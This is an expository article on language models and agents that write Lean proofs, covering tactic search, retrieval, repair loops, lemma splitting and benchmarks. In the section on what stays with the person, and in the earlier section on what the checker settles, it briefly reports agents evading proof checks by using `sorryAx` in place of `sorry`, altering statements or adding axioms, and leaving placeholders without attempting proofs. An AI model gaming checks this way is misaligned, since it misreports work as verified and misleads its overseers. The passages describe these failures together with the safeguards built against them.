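# Building Mathematical Proofs with AI That Proposes Lemmas, Definitions and Goals

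## What does it mean for a person and a model to build a proof together?

A proof assistant is a program in which mathematicians write definitions, statements and proofs as code, and which checks every step of the reasoning. Until recently, people supplied nearly all of the mathematical ideas, while the software checked the proofs and automated some routine work. In *AlephZero and Mathematical Experience* (2023), Simon DeDeo, who studies reasoning at Carnegie Mellon University and the Santa Fe Institute, predicted that this division of labour might soon loosen. DeDeo expected code-completion models inside proof assistants to do more than fill small gaps: they would propose new definitions, try to prove lemmas (intermediate statements) of their own, and draw the human partner into "new goals that may be only partially transparent". DeDeo called this co-construction.

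The essay's title refers to a thought experiment by Akshay Venkatesh, a mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 2018. Venkatesh imagined a machine called AlephZero, named after AlphaZero, the program that mastered Go by playing against itself. *Will Machines Have Good Mathematical Taste?* (Woit, 2022) quotes the passage in which AlephZero teaches itself school and college mathematics, then works through every exercise in a long series of graduate textbooks. The next morning, mathematicians download copies and run them on their own computers, and Venkatesh asks what happens over the following decade. In October 2022, the Fields Institute in Toronto held a symposium on such questions, where most participants took up points from Venkatesh's essay (Harris, 2022, *Notes from the 2022 Fields Medal Symposium*).

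Most of DeDeo's essay concerns how a machine like AlephZero would affect mathematicians' experience of getting stuck, making errors and knowing what a theorem is about. The prediction about co-construction comes in the last part and doesn't depend on such a machine. It starts from Codex, a code-completion model OpenAI described in 2021. DeDeo observed that such systems could already suggest next steps and respond to criticism and coaching, and that people were already combining them with proof assistants.

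### One theorem in Lean

Among mathematicians the most popular proof assistant is Lean, according to Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*. Leonardo de Moura introduced it in 2013 while working at Microsoft. A short example from Liehr, Muñoz-Lahoz and Taylor, in *A Beginner's Guide on How to Autoformalize Mathematics in Lean*, contains most of the vocabulary:

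```
theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry
```

The first line names the theorem, introduces two real numbers `a` and `b`, and gives the hypotheses `ha` and `hb` that neither number is negative. The colon at the end of that line separates the hypotheses from the conclusion, which is that the geometric mean of the two numbers is at most their arithmetic mean. The proof goes after `:=`, but it hasn't been written yet, so `sorry` takes its place. Mathlib's manual describes `sorry` as a temporary placeholder that lets people write the skeleton of a proof first and fill in the missing parts later. Lean still compiles the file, but issues a warning. A separate command lists the axioms behind any theorem, which reveals whether an earlier result it uses still contains a placeholder.

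Suppose a user deletes the placeholder and starts on the proof. Lean then displays a goal, the statement that remains to be proved, together with the facts available for proving it. (DeDeo's "goals" are goals in the everyday sense, new things to aim for.) The user works on the goal with tactics, commands that either close it or turn it into simpler goals. To show that √x ≤ y, for instance, it is enough to show that y is not negative and that x ≤ y². A tactic that applies this fact replaces the original goal with two others:

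- 0 ≤ (a + b)/2
- ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)²

The inequality 0 ≤ (a + b)/2 follows from `ha` and `hb`, and a tactic that reasons about signs will close it. For the other goal, the right side minus the left side equals (a − b)²/4, and a square is never negative. Given that hint, a tactic for polynomial inequalities closes the goal, and no goals remain.

Tactics are elaborate programs, and some of them search for a proof in ways that no user follows in detail. Lean therefore doesn't rely on tactics being free of bugs. Each tactic has to build a piece of a proof term, an explicit object that records the whole derivation, and the kernel checks the finished term. *Type Checking in Lean 4* describes the kernel as a program with the minimum machinery needed to construct expressions in Lean's logic and check them. According to Lean's language reference, the worst a faulty tactic can produce is a confusing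 error message, never a wrong proof. This also makes Lean well suited to working with a language model that is often wrong, because the kernel applies the same rules to a proof whether a person, a tactic or a model wrote it.

Nearly all proofs build on existing definitions and theorems. The fact about √x ≤ y comes from Mathlib, Lean's shared library, as does the definition of the square-root sign. Human experts review the library, and any user can cite its contents. According to Hales, it contains nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions from more than 700 contributors.

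### Completion models and agents

A completion model is a language model that continues a text by choosing one likely fragment after another. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) describes Codex, a GPT model trained further on 159 gigabytes of public Python code. A version of Codex powered GitHub Copilot, which suggests code inside a programmer's editor. To test Codex, the researchers gave it the opening line of a function and a description in English, and let it write the rest. On 164 hand-written problems, its first attempt was correct 28.8% of the time. With a hundred attempts per problem, at least one was correct for 70.2% of the problems.

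The gap between those two figures explains much of the appeal of proof assistants. Someone has to pick out the good attempt. In ordinary programming that takes test cases, which check only some of a function's behaviour and can miss a fault. In Lean, the kernel checks each attempt, and any proof it accepts is valid.

Chen and colleagues also had to cut Codex off at certain markers, such as the start of a new function, because otherwise it finished the function they had asked for and kept writing. In a Lean file, another lemma or a definition often follows a finished proof, so a model that merely continues the file will sooner or later write those too. DeDeo's step from filling gaps to proposing mathematics is therefore mechanically small, though the additional lemmas may not be any good.

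In practice, people kept close control over completion models. *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder et al., 2026) studied seven people translating proofs into Lean, before agents came into wide use. Five of the seven did most of the work themselves and used AI for light autocompletion or for finding lemmas in the library. One participant described Copilot as "intelligent autocomplete" that rarely produced a correct proof but guessed names and patterns very well. Another preferred to start function names and definitions by hand to have more control over the shape of the project.

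An agent is a language model that runs tools in a loop. A fair example is Lea, which Patel, Arturi and colleagues built for mathematicians (*Lea*, 2026). The model picks an action, such as editing the Lean file, searching the library or checking a proof. The software carries it out and returns the result, including any error messages, and the model uses the result to pick its next action. Lea also keeps a blueprint, a plan that breaks the theorem into lemmas and records which depends on which, and it can hand individual lemmas to sub-agents that work in parallel.

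With a completion model, a person chooses where in the file to work and looks at each suggestion as it appears, whereas an agent also chooses where to work. In Patel and colleagues' trial, a mathematician outlined the proof of an identity about partitions (the ways of writing a whole number as a sum) in a few chat messages, deliberately giving little mathematical content. The agent proposed the definitions and the approach. Most of the mathematician's 28 messages only confirmed a proposal, while the system called on sub-agents 38 times. This is already close to what DeDeo meant by co-construction, although the person chose the theorem.

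### What the checker settles

DeDeo's prediction includes four kinds of proposal, and Lean checks each to a different extent. The examples in the table all concern the inequality between the two means.

| Proposal | Example | What the checker settles | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filled gap | Tactics that replace `sorry` | Whether the proof is correct, completely | Whether the proof is readable |
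| A lemma | ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)² for all real a and b | Whether its proof is correct, and so whether it is true | Whether it is useful |
| A definition | The geometric mean of a and b is √(ab) | Whether it is well formed | Whether it means what mathematicians mean by the term |
| A new target | The same inequality for any number of terms | Nothing, until a proof or a refutation exists | Whether it is worth pursuing |

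A person has already fixed the statement of a gap, so the kernel can check whatever proof fills it. That check is enough only if no placeholder remains, the proof adds no new axiom, and the statement is still the one the person wrote. Patel and colleagues point out that AI-written proofs can compile while breaking either of the last two conditions. Lea therefore also runs SafeVerify, a tool that replays the proof in the kernel, compares each statement with the original and permits only a fixed list of axioms. Lean's reference manual similarly distinguishes honest attempts, which may contain mistakes, from attempts that might be meant to mislead, for which it recommends additional precautions. With those precautions and a sound kernel, nobody needs to read the proof to know that it is correct.

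The kernel also guarantees that a proved lemma is true, but this guarantee is less useful here because a true lemma may not help with the proof. For example, a + b = b + a is true but does nothing to prove the inequality. Late in the trial of Lea, one sub-agent proved a trivial restatement of an earlier lemma instead of the statement it was supposed to prove, and the mathematician had to step in. A partial mechanical test is to check whether the main theorem's proof cites the lemma and compiles. Passing this test shows that the lemma was used at least once, but not that the proof needed it or that anyone will want it again.

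Lean's guarantee doesn't cover whether a definition captures the intended concept. Lean checks that the parts of a definition fit together, so that √(ab) really is a real number when a and b are. But it would also accept a definition that made the geometric mean of any two numbers equal to 0. The theorem would then reduce to 0 ≤ (a + b)/2, and its proof would still be valid. Real projects have gone wrong in this way. *A correspondence problem for mathematical proof* (DeDeo and Duede, 2026) describes an early attempt to formalize quadratic reciprocity, a classical theorem about prime numbers, in the proof assistant Isabelle. No number satisfied its definition of "prime", so the theorem held only because it applied to nothing.

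Checking helps least when the proposal is a new target. Lean can check a proof of the statement once somebody has one, but a correct proof doesn't make the statement interesting. DeDeo writes that there are infinitely many mathematical truths, and that "most of them do not add up to much". The proof assistant also doesn't record what a proposal is for. It displays the goal and stores the proof, so a person who wants to know why a model steered the work towards one statement rather than another has to find out by other means. This is one way a target can be "only partially transparent" even though a person can inspect every line of the code.

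### From 2021 to late 2026

Lean users had found the weak point two years before DeDeo's essay. In August 2021, the month after Chen and colleagues' paper on Codex, a user called Golol started an argument on the Lean community's forum, which the Zulip Chat Archive preserves as *Large transformer models like OpenAI Codex and Lean* (2021). Golol wrote that programmers who use Codex have to worry about bugs, but in formal mathematics anyone can see immediately whether the model's code has achieved the goal. Golol conceded that the user must still check the statements of theorems and definitions, but held that any proof that works is good enough.

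Yaël Dillies replied: "Mostly yes, but definitions escape that pattern." Dillies added that it is very hard to know that a definition is right before proving what one wants to prove about it. Golol asked whether this applied to new definitions or to existing ones brought into Lean. Dillies answered that it applied to both, because mathematical definitions often need some adaptation for technical reasons. For example, Mathlib defines √x for every real number x and gives it the value 0 when x is negative, since functions in Lean must return a value for every input of the right type. This convention does no harm in the inequality between the means, where the hypotheses exclude negative numbers, but a reader who didn't know about it could easily misread some other theorem.

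Golol thought the difficulty was manageable once a project has settled how to represent its basic objects in Lean. That seems right for routine additions to a mature theory. It doesn't help much with the basic objects themselves, or with definitions that nobody has written down before, which DeDeo's prediction includes.

The rest of the thread was mostly about effort. Golol imagined a model that would prove 19 out of 20 goals from a moderately detailed description, and 19 out of 20 of the rest once the user had broken them into small pieces, leaving one goal in 400 for a friend who knew Lean well. Justus Springer doubted that newcomers would get that far, because they would have to debug the model's failed proofs, which takes long experience with Lean. Mario Carneiro replied that the same could be said of sledgehammer, a tool that calls automatic provers from within Isabelle, and that Isabelle's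 users did not think they were doing ordinary informal mathematics. Golol answered that an automatic prover works from known facts and a goal, whereas a language model can also take instructions in plain language.

Springer's doubt was reasonable in 2021 but no longer holds. Liehr and colleagues, writing in November 2026, report that language models can now produce one-off verifications of very deep results almost on their own, and they offer basic prompts for any largely self-contained paper under 150 pages. Dillies's objection has held up much better. Liehr and colleagues also advise mathematicians to learn to read Lean even if they never write it, because a Lean certificate does not guarantee that a statement means what its author thinks it means.

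Progress since DeDeo's essay has therefore been large but uneven. Hales dates practical autoformalization, the translation of ordinary mathematical text into a proof assistant's language by AI, to 2026, and the results already include Fermat's Last Theorem. Agents now write whole developments, including their own lemmas and definitions, though in most of this work a person still picks the theorem. To see what agents do with more freedom, Gyevnár and DeDeo (2026), in *Autonomous AI Agents Systematically Diverge From Human Preferences in Proof Formalization*, replayed the histories of nine Lean projects and told three models, since replaced by newer ones, to "take the next step". The agents mostly filled gaps. Depending on the model, between 59% and 92% of the existing definitions and lemmas they changed contained a placeholder, compared with 19% for the people who had worked on the projects.

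## How does a completion model fill a gap in a proof?

Filling a gap means replacing a `sorry` with tactics that leave no goals. Models were already doing this when DeDeo's essay appeared. In 2021, a specially trained model generated one tactic at a time while a search program chose which approach to pursue. By 2026, a general-purpose agent usually edited the file and read Lean's error messages. Both methods depend on Lean to reject whatever doesn't work.

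### Predicting the next tactic

*Proof Artifact Co-Training for Theorem Proving with Language Models* (Han, Rute and colleagues, 2021) describes an early language-model prover for Lean. Each training example paired a goal, as Lean displays it, with the tactic that a human had typed at that point. After training on many such pairs, the model could continue a new goal with a tactic that someone might plausibly have typed there, including any lemma names or formulas the tactic needed.

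Human-written proofs in Lean were too scarce to train a large model well, so the researchers created nine more training tasks from the proof terms that Lean builds internally, such as naming the next lemma or restoring a missing piece of a term. Adding these tasks raised the model's success rate on 3,071 test theorems from 32% to 48%.

This model was given only the goal, whereas a completion model in an editor also gets the file above the cursor, with the project's definitions, naming conventions and recent proofs. This context helps a good deal, because neighbouring theorems often have nearly the same proof. *LeanDojo* (Yang, Swope and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from Mathlib, where two consecutive lemmas about quaternions have identical one-line proofs.

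A language model assigns probabilities to possible continuations, so a program can sample many candidate tactics for the same goal. Lean then runs each of them. If a candidate names a lemma that doesn't exist, or applies a real lemma to a goal it doesn't fit, Lean reports an error and the program drops it. The remaining tactics either close the goal or leave new goals. But a tactic can run without error and still make no progress, as usually happens when it just swaps the two sides of an equation, so the program also needs a way to choose among the remaining tactics and undo bad choices.

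### Best-first search

Best-first search keeps a list of scored partial proofs and always works next on the one with the highest score. In Han and colleagues' version, the program takes that partial proof off the list, prompts the model for tactics, runs them in Lean and adds the new partial proof from each tactic that succeeds. It stops when a partial proof has no goals left, the list is empty or time runs out.

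A common score is the sum of the log probabilities of the tactics used so far. If the model gave the tactics t₁, …, tₖ the probabilities p₁, …, pₖ, the score is

log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₖ.

A sequence's score is the logarithm of the probability that the model would produce the whole sequence. Since probabilities are at most 1, scores are zero or negative, and a score closer to zero is better.

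The table shows a search for a proof of the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, for nonnegative a and b. The probabilities are made up, and the logarithms are natural.

| Round | Starting from | Candidate tactic | Probability | Result in Lean | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The theorem | Rewrite √(ab) as √a·√b | 0.5 | **A:** √a·√b ≤ (a + b)/2 remains | −0.69 |
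| 1 | The theorem | Apply the fact about √x ≤ y | 0.3 | **B:** two goals remain | −1.20 |
| 1 | The theorem | Reason about signs | 0.2 | Error | Dropped |
| 2 | A | Linear arithmetic | 0.4 | Error | Dropped |
| 2 | A | Swap √a and √b | 0.1 | **C:** √b·√a ≤ (a + b)/2 remains | −3.00 |
| 3 | B | Reason about signs | 0.8 | **D:** only ab ≤ ((a + b)/2)² remains | −1.43 |
| 4 | D | Polynomial inequality, with the hint (a − b)² ≥ 0 | 0.5 | No goals remain | −2.12 |

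The model rates splitting the square root as the most probable first step, so the search tries that first. In round 2 the only suggestion left is a pointless swap, which lowers the score to log(0.5 × 0.1) = −3.00. B now has the best score, so the search returns to it and finishes the proof from there. A program that always followed the top suggestion would have stayed with √a·√b. That goal can be proved using (√a − √b)² ≥ 0, but the imaginary model didn't suggest it.

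The example also shows that the score is crude. It measures how typical a tactic is of human proofs, which is a poor guide to how much work remains. Each extra tactic can only lower the score, so a long correct proof tends to rank below short wrong starts. Han and colleagues also had to limit the search to 512 rounds, five seconds per tactic and ten minutes per theorem. In the five weeks after they collected their data, Mathlib gained 2,807 theorems, many of them about new definitions. The search proved 37% of the new theorems with the model and 22% with a fixed list of tactics instead.

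### Finding the right lemma

The search above succeeds only if the model suggests the fact about √x ≤ y, which requires producing the fact's exact name in Mathlib. A model can memorize names it has seen often in training, but not the name of a lemma added after its training ended.

Yang and colleagues dealt with this by retrieval, which means looking up candidate lemmas and showing them to the model along with the goal. Their system, ReProver, uses a neural network f to turn the goal s and every lemma or definition p into lists of numbers, or vectors. It then ranks the library by the cosine of the angle between the vectors:

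similarity(s, p) = f(s)·f(p) / (‖f(s)‖ ‖f(p)‖).

The network learns from human proofs to map a goal and the lemmas used on it to vectors that point in similar directions. The library's vectors can be computed in advance, so each search only requires computing the goal's vector. ReProver takes the 100 best matches, adds them to the goal and cuts the combined text to a fixed length before the model writes a tactic.

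Two changes improved the ranking. A Lean proof can use only what comes earlier in its file or in imported files, so the researchers excluded everything else, which cut the candidates from 130,262 to about 33,000 on average. They also trained the network on wrong lemmas from the same file as the right one, because early versions kept confusing the two.

ReProver proved 51.2% of the test theorems, against 47.6% for the same design without retrieval and 29.0% for GPT-4. These figures overstate the ability of all three systems, because choosing test theorems at random leaves near-copies of them in the training data. On a harder test, where every proof needed a lemma or definition that no training proof had used, the figures fell to 26.3%, 23.2% and 7.4%. Retrieval added about three or four percentage points in both tests. It was still unreliable, since its ten best matches on the harder test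 contained only 27.6% of the lemmas and definitions used in the human proofs.

### Lean Copilot

*Lean Copilot* (Song, Yang and Anandkumar, 2024) runs this method inside the editor, with ReProver as the default model. A user who types `suggest_tactics` gets a list of candidate tactics that Lean has already run. A candidate appears in green if it finishes the proof and in blue if goals remain, with those goals listed. A second command, `search_proof`, searches for a complete proof. It builds on Aesop, an existing Lean tool that runs a best-first search with a fixed set of rules, and adds tactics that the model writes for each new goal.

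The researchers tested the commands on 168 theorems from the textbook *Mathematics in Lean*, whose proofs average nearly six tactics. They entered each textbook proof one tactic at a time, checking after each tactic whether the tool could finish the rest.

| Tool | Theorems proved with no help | Tactics entered by hand, on average | Proof steps automated, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesop | 24.4% | 3.86 | 40.1% |
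| `suggest_tactics` | 45.2% | 3.10 | 58.3% |
| `search_proof` | 63.7% | 2.08 | 74.2% |

These numbers measure how much typing the tool could save on textbook exercises. The experiment used the textbook's own proof in place of a user, so it doesn't show how much time a person would save or how they would choose among suggestions. Aesop also ran without the custom rules that an experienced user might have given it.

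### From whole proofs to repair

A program can also ask the model for an entire proof at once. This requires no search, but one wrong name makes the whole proof fail. Agrawal, Gadgil and colleagues (2022) tried this with Codex in *Towards a Mathematics Formalisation Assistant Using Large Language Models*. The study is better known for its other half, on translating statements from English into Lean. That half used 120 short statements, including 80 that were deliberately silly or false, such as "every ring is a field", so that Codex was unlikely to have seen them before. The researchers showed Codex similar statements from Mathlib, sampled several translations and dropped those that Lean could not interpret. Codex translated nearly 75% of the statements correctly.

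Codex did much worse on proofs. For each of 13 undergraduate theorems, the researchers gave it a written proof of two or three paragraphs to translate into Lean, and no output was completely correct. They judged that repairing the outputs would still save a person significant effort for about half of the proofs and some effort for the rest.

Agents repair a proof by compiling each version and using Lean's errors to correct the next. *SorryDB* (Letson, Sarra and colleagues, 2026) compared this loop with plain sampling on 1,000 real `sorry` gaps from public Lean projects, using models current in January 2026. General-purpose models filled between 5% and 11% of the gaps at the first attempt. The best of them filled 20.5% with 32 independent attempts, while an agent allowed up to 16 rounds of compiling and repairing filled 30.3%. A collection of ordinary Lean tactics, with no language model,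 filled 8.4%, more than GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5 did at the first attempt. Nobody knows how many of the 1,000 gaps can be filled, since some of the statements may be false.

One of the gaps, from a project on Brownian motion, required a proof that if a random path is continuous from the right and has limits from the left, then so is the square of its norm. A specialized prover wrote an outline with `sorry` at every step. A Gemini model with a library search tool cited a lemma called `continuous_comp`, which doesn't exist. The same model without the search tool, working only from Lean's error messages, went back to the project's definition of such paths and proved its two conditions separately. The search tool helped slightly over all 1,000 gaps, but here the agent kept searching for a lemma when it could have written the proof directly.

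### General agents in 2026

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, November 2026) provides the clearest evidence for the repair loop. Its 341 tasks come from 24 advanced mathematical sources, mostly course materials. People wrote and checked the formal statements, and the agent gets the written proof to work from. Of the 230 tasks with a single gap, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 6 in a single attempt and 163 when it worked as an agent.

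An agent also gets far more computation than a single answer does, so that comparison alone doesn't prove that Lean's feedback made the difference. A second experiment, on a smaller set of 72 tasks, gave stronger evidence by keeping the loop and the budget but removing tools. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 43 or 44 tasks with every tool, 44 without the dedicated library search, and 4 when it couldn't run Lean. Running Lean was therefore essential, but an agent that could search the library's files itself hardly needed dedicated retrieval, which had been the main idea of 2023.

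The strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, solved 281 of the 341 tasks, with a spending limit of $200 per task. Fifty-nine tasks were not solved by any model. Success depended little on the field of mathematics and much more on how much supporting material a proof needed, including new lemmas.

Moalla, Rammal and colleagues (2026), in *h1*, asked how elaborate the software around the model has to be. Unlike many recent provers, their program, h1, doesn't impose a plan on the model or divide the work among specialized agents. The model edits one file, and Lean compiles it after every edit. When the model submits a proof, a separate checker compares it with the original statement. If the checker rejects it, a language model summarizes the progress and the failed approaches, and work resumes from the same file. With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of the 672 problems in PutnamBench, a set of undergraduate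 competition problems, with one run each, and further attempts settled the other two. With GPT-5.6 Sol, it solved 90 of the 100 problems in FATE-X, a set of algebra problems at or above the level of doctoral qualifying exams.

With Claude Opus 4.8 as its model, Claude Code, a general coding agent, solved 63 of the FATE-X problems in its standard form and 73 with h1's instructions and Lean tools. The same model inside h1 solved 83. Part of the remaining difference arose because Claude Code could stop without submitting its proof to the checker, or stop after a rejection, whereas h1 started another round.

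### What stays with the person, and what it costs

In all of these systems, a person or an existing library supplies the statement, so the model can't change what counts as success, but enforcing this takes some care. Letson and colleagues found agents using `sorryAx`, the axiom behind the placeholder `sorry`, to get past a check that looked only for `sorry` itself. Arnal and colleagues compare the agent's solution with the original statement and also run accepted proofs through a second, independent kernel. The second kernel is a sensible precaution because Lean's own kernel has had a soundness bug, which could let a false statement through. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a Lean blog, treats such checks as useful evidence but recommends further tests when AI wrote the code.

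Whoever controls the statement is also responsible for its mistakes. When Moalla and colleagues ran the agent h1 on a public collection of open conjectures, it disproved a formal version of the Poincaré conjecture, which mathematicians proved two decades ago. The formal version was false because it lacked a hypothesis, and a person still had to notice the error and correct the statement.

A correct proof can still be poor code. *Semi-Autonomous Formalization of the Vlasov-Maxwell-Landau Equilibrium* (March 2026) records 17,334 tool calls by Claude Code over 12 days, mostly to read, edit and run files. The agent left unused lemmas and outdated definitions in the code, and sometimes typed `sorry` without attempting the proof. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes AI-written Lean as extremely poor in February but dramatically better nine months later.

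How much this matters depends on what the proof is for. Liehr and colleagues care little about the code when they only want to know whether a paper's theorem is correct. In a shared library, other people have to build on the proof, wait for it to compile and fix it when a new version of Lean breaks it. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (2026), Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues welcome a large, coordinated effort to formalize mathematics, but warn that a badly executed one would probably do lasting damage.

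Machines can do some of the cleaning up. In *Par for the Proof*, Rao, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had an agent rewrite 60 existing proofs and used Lean to measure every attempt. On average, the new proofs were 80% shorter and took 83% less work to check. They still compiled on all the other Lean versions in the test, and each rewrite cost under $3. This deals with slow proofs and partly with brittle ones. It helps readers less, because the agent's score didn't include readability, and one way to shorten a proof was to replace its last few steps with a single call to an automatic tactic.

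## How does a model come up with lemmas of its own, and are they any good?

When a model fills a gap, someone has already written the statement it has to prove. Longer proofs also need intermediate statements that are in neither the file nor Mathlib. Models now come up with these by splitting the current goal into smaller ones, or by conjecturing facts in advance and keeping those they can prove.

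### Splitting a goal

Often a lemma is just the step at which a proof got stuck. *Can LLM Aid in Solving Constraints with Inductive Definitions?* (2026) has a small example, a proof by induction that xy = yx for whole numbers. Suppose the equation holds for x, and consider x + 1. By the definition of multiplication, (x + 1)y = xy + y, and the induction hypothesis turns this into yx + y. The proof has to arrive at y(x + 1), but no available fact connects the two expressions. The prompt tells the model to write down the missing link as a conjecture:

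yx + y = y(x + 1).

This conjecture is enough to finish the proof. But an automatic prover couldn't prove it in 20 minutes, so the model applied the same method to the conjecture and produced another lemma.

In Lean, a model can set out all the lemmas for a theorem at once in a proof sketch. A sketch for the inequality between the geometric and arithmetic means might look like this:

```
lemma mean_nonneg (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
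    0 ≤ (a + b) / 2 := by
  sorry

lemma mul_le_sq_mean (a b : ℝ) :
    a * b ≤ ((a + b) / 2) ^ 2 := by
  sorry

theorem sqrt_mul_le_half_add (a b : ℝ) (ha : 0 ≤ a) (hb : 0 ≤ b) :
    √(a * b) ≤ (a + b) / 2 :=
  Real.sqrt_le_iff.mpr ⟨mean_nonneg a b ha hb, mul_le_sq_mean a b⟩
```

The theorem at the bottom has a finished proof, which cites the two lemmas above it. If Lean accepts the file, the theorem is true provided that both lemmas are. The whole procedure, called recursive decomposition, runs as follows:

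1. The model tries to prove the goal directly. If that fails, it writes a sketch.
2. Lean checks that the lemmas in the sketch imply the goal.
3. Each lemma becomes a goal of its own, which the model proves or splits again.
4. Once every lemma has a proof, no placeholders remain and the original goal has a complete proof.

Splitting could go on forever, so *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) limits both its depth and the number of attempts. The system in *Turing Agent* (2026) doesn't start work on any lemma until Lean has accepted step 2, and then gives independent lemmas to several agents at once.

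The same procedure works for research mathematics. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe a platform where agents post sketches and prove each other's lemmas. Their main example is the Sensitivity Conjecture, which Hao Huang proved in 2019. An n-dimensional cube has 2ⁿ corners, and two corners are neighbours if an edge joins them. Huang showed that any set of 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1 corners, one more than half, contains a corner with at least √n neighbours in the set. The proof rests on three lemmas:

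- If one labels the edges +1 or −1 in a particular pattern and records the labels in a matrix, half of its 2ⁿ eigenvalues equal √n and the other half equal −√n.
- If one keeps only m rows of a symmetric N × N matrix and the matching columns, the largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at least the (N − m + 1)th largest eigenvalue of the original.
- The largest eigenvalue of the smaller matrix is at most the largest number of neighbours that any chosen corner has within the set.

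With N = 2ⁿ and m = 2ⁿ⁻¹ + 1, N − m + 1 is 2ⁿ⁻¹, and the 2ⁿ⁻¹th largest eigenvalue of the full matrix is still √n. The smaller matrix therefore has an eigenvalue of at least √n, so some corner has at least √n neighbours. The argument uses only the statements of the lemmas, so different agents can work on their proofs separately.

### Telling a good split from a bad one

Lean's check of the sketch accepts two kinds of useless split. One relies on a false lemma. For example, the claim that √(ab) is at most the smaller of two nonnegative numbers a and b would imply the inequality between the means, √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2, because the smaller of two numbers never exceeds their average. But the claim is false for a = 1 and b = 4, where √(ab) is 2. The other kind restates the goal as a lemma, which is then as hard to prove as the goal.

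*Goedel-Code-Prover* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) guards against both. The system proves in Lean that short programs meet their specifications, using a fairly small 8-billion-parameter model both to split goals into lemmas and to prove the lemmas. In each round it picks the most complicated open goal and proposes a split. Lean must accept a proof that derives the goal from the lemmas and cites every one of them. A tool called quickcheck then tries random values in each lemma, and the system discards the whole split if any lemma fails. Splitting ends after 128 rounds, or sooner if another split would leave more than 32 lemmas open. The model then has up to 128 rounds to write and repair a proof of each lemma.

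To rank the splits that pass both checks, the system counts the operators in each statement, such as "and", "for all", plus signs and list functions. If d(G) is the count for the goal and d(L₁), …, d(Lₖ) are the counts for the lemmas, the score is

S = max(1 − D/d(G), 0), where D = T log(e^(d(L₁)/T) + … + e^(d(Lₖ)/T)).

T is a smoothing constant, and D is close to the operator count of the largest lemma. One task concerns a program that finds the only unrepeated number in a list. Its goal has 18 operators, and a good split produces two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators. If T is set to 1 for illustration, D is about 8.3 and the score is about 0.54. A lemma that restates the goal has the same operator count, so it scores 0.

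Counting operators is a crude way to measure difficulty, since a theorem with a short statement can be very hard to prove, as Fermat's Last Theorem was. It still worked well for these programs. Among 189 introductory programming tasks, a task that the system proved had a better score than one it didn't prove about 90% of the time.

The model often failed these checks. Depending on the test set, Lean rejected between 45% and 59% of the proposed splits because the proof from the lemmas failed, and quickcheck refuted at least one lemma in 32% to 46% of the runs. With the checks in place, splitting helped a great deal. On the introductory tasks, Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% when it wrote whole proofs, and 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro first split the goals. The specially trained model proved 68.8% when it did both the splitting and the proving. Over all 427 tasks it proved 62.0%, against 23.8% for the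 best other prover. Li and colleagues point out that they didn't give the other provers the same amount of computation, so some of this lead may come from longer search.

### Conjecturing in advance

To split a goal well, a model needs at least a rough idea of the proof. *Seed-Prover* (2025), from ByteDance, describes a system that can start without one. Given a hard competition problem, the model first lists properties that might hold. For example, if the problem asks for all functions that satisfy some equation, the model might conjecture that any such function is injective, or periodic, or increasing. Each request produces 10 to 50 conjectures, and in the setting that uses the most compute, the system collects about 5,000 before it starts on the proof.

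It then tries to prove or disprove every conjecture. It adds the ones it proves to a pool of lemmas, which the model uses to suggest more. After several days the pool holds several thousand facts, too many to show the model at once, so the system ranks them by how often attempts to prove them succeeded, how relevant another model rates them, and how long their proofs are. It keeps a few hundred for the final attempt. The researchers found that lemmas with a low success rate were often crucial to the final proof. Among lemmas that already have proofs, a hard one saves more work. This doesn't conflict with Goedel-Code-Prover's preference for lemmas that look easy, because that preference applies to lemmas nobody has proved yet, and easy ones are more likely to be proved.

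At the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, ByteDance's systems solved four of the six problems by the deadline and a fifth afterwards. A separate geometry program solved one of these five, and three of the others needed the setting that used the most computation. On PutnamBench, which then had 657 problems, Seed-Prover proved 201 by repairing whole proofs and 331 when it also worked separately on difficult lemmas it had failed to prove, though the higher figure also reflects more computation. Training penalized the model for starting on a theorem without first writing lemmas, so its habit of writing lemmas first came partly from the reward.

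*Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) describes ByteDance's next version, which works more like an ordinary agent. The model submits one lemma at a time. If a lemma compiles, the model keeps it to use later in the same problem.

### Libraries that outlast one problem

Human mathematicians also reuse lemmas from one problem in the next. An earlier system, LEGO-Prover, was meant to do this by building a library as it worked. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined its published logs and found exactly one stored lemma that appeared word for word in two solutions. A search by name alone found few others, none in more than two solutions. When the researchers stopped the system from sharing lemmas between problems, it did about as well as before, although that test covered only 12 problems. A follow-up, *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), also looked for lemmas copied with small edits and found that LEGO-Prover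 used lemmas within a problem but didn't reuse them across problems.

Keeping the library small gave better results. *DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that alternates between two phases. In the "wake" phase, it tries to prove 100 training problems, splitting the hard ones and saving the lemmas. In the "sleep" phase, it groups similar lemmas and asks a model for a more general lemma to cover each group. It then proves the new lemmas, removes duplicates and drops those it rarely uses, so the library never exceeds 100 lemmas.

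On 154 new problems about inequalities, the system proved 104 with its library and 55 without one. A version that built its library in a single pass proved 76. When the researchers also removed the grouping step, the library held so many true lemmas that the model had trouble finding the useful ones, and it proved 53 problems, slightly fewer than with no library.

Lemmas about inequalities were reused more often than lemmas about number theory. The new proofs cited 35 of the 41 inequality lemmas, but only 29 of the 75 number theory lemmas. This is probably because competition inequalities can usually be proved with the same few tricks.

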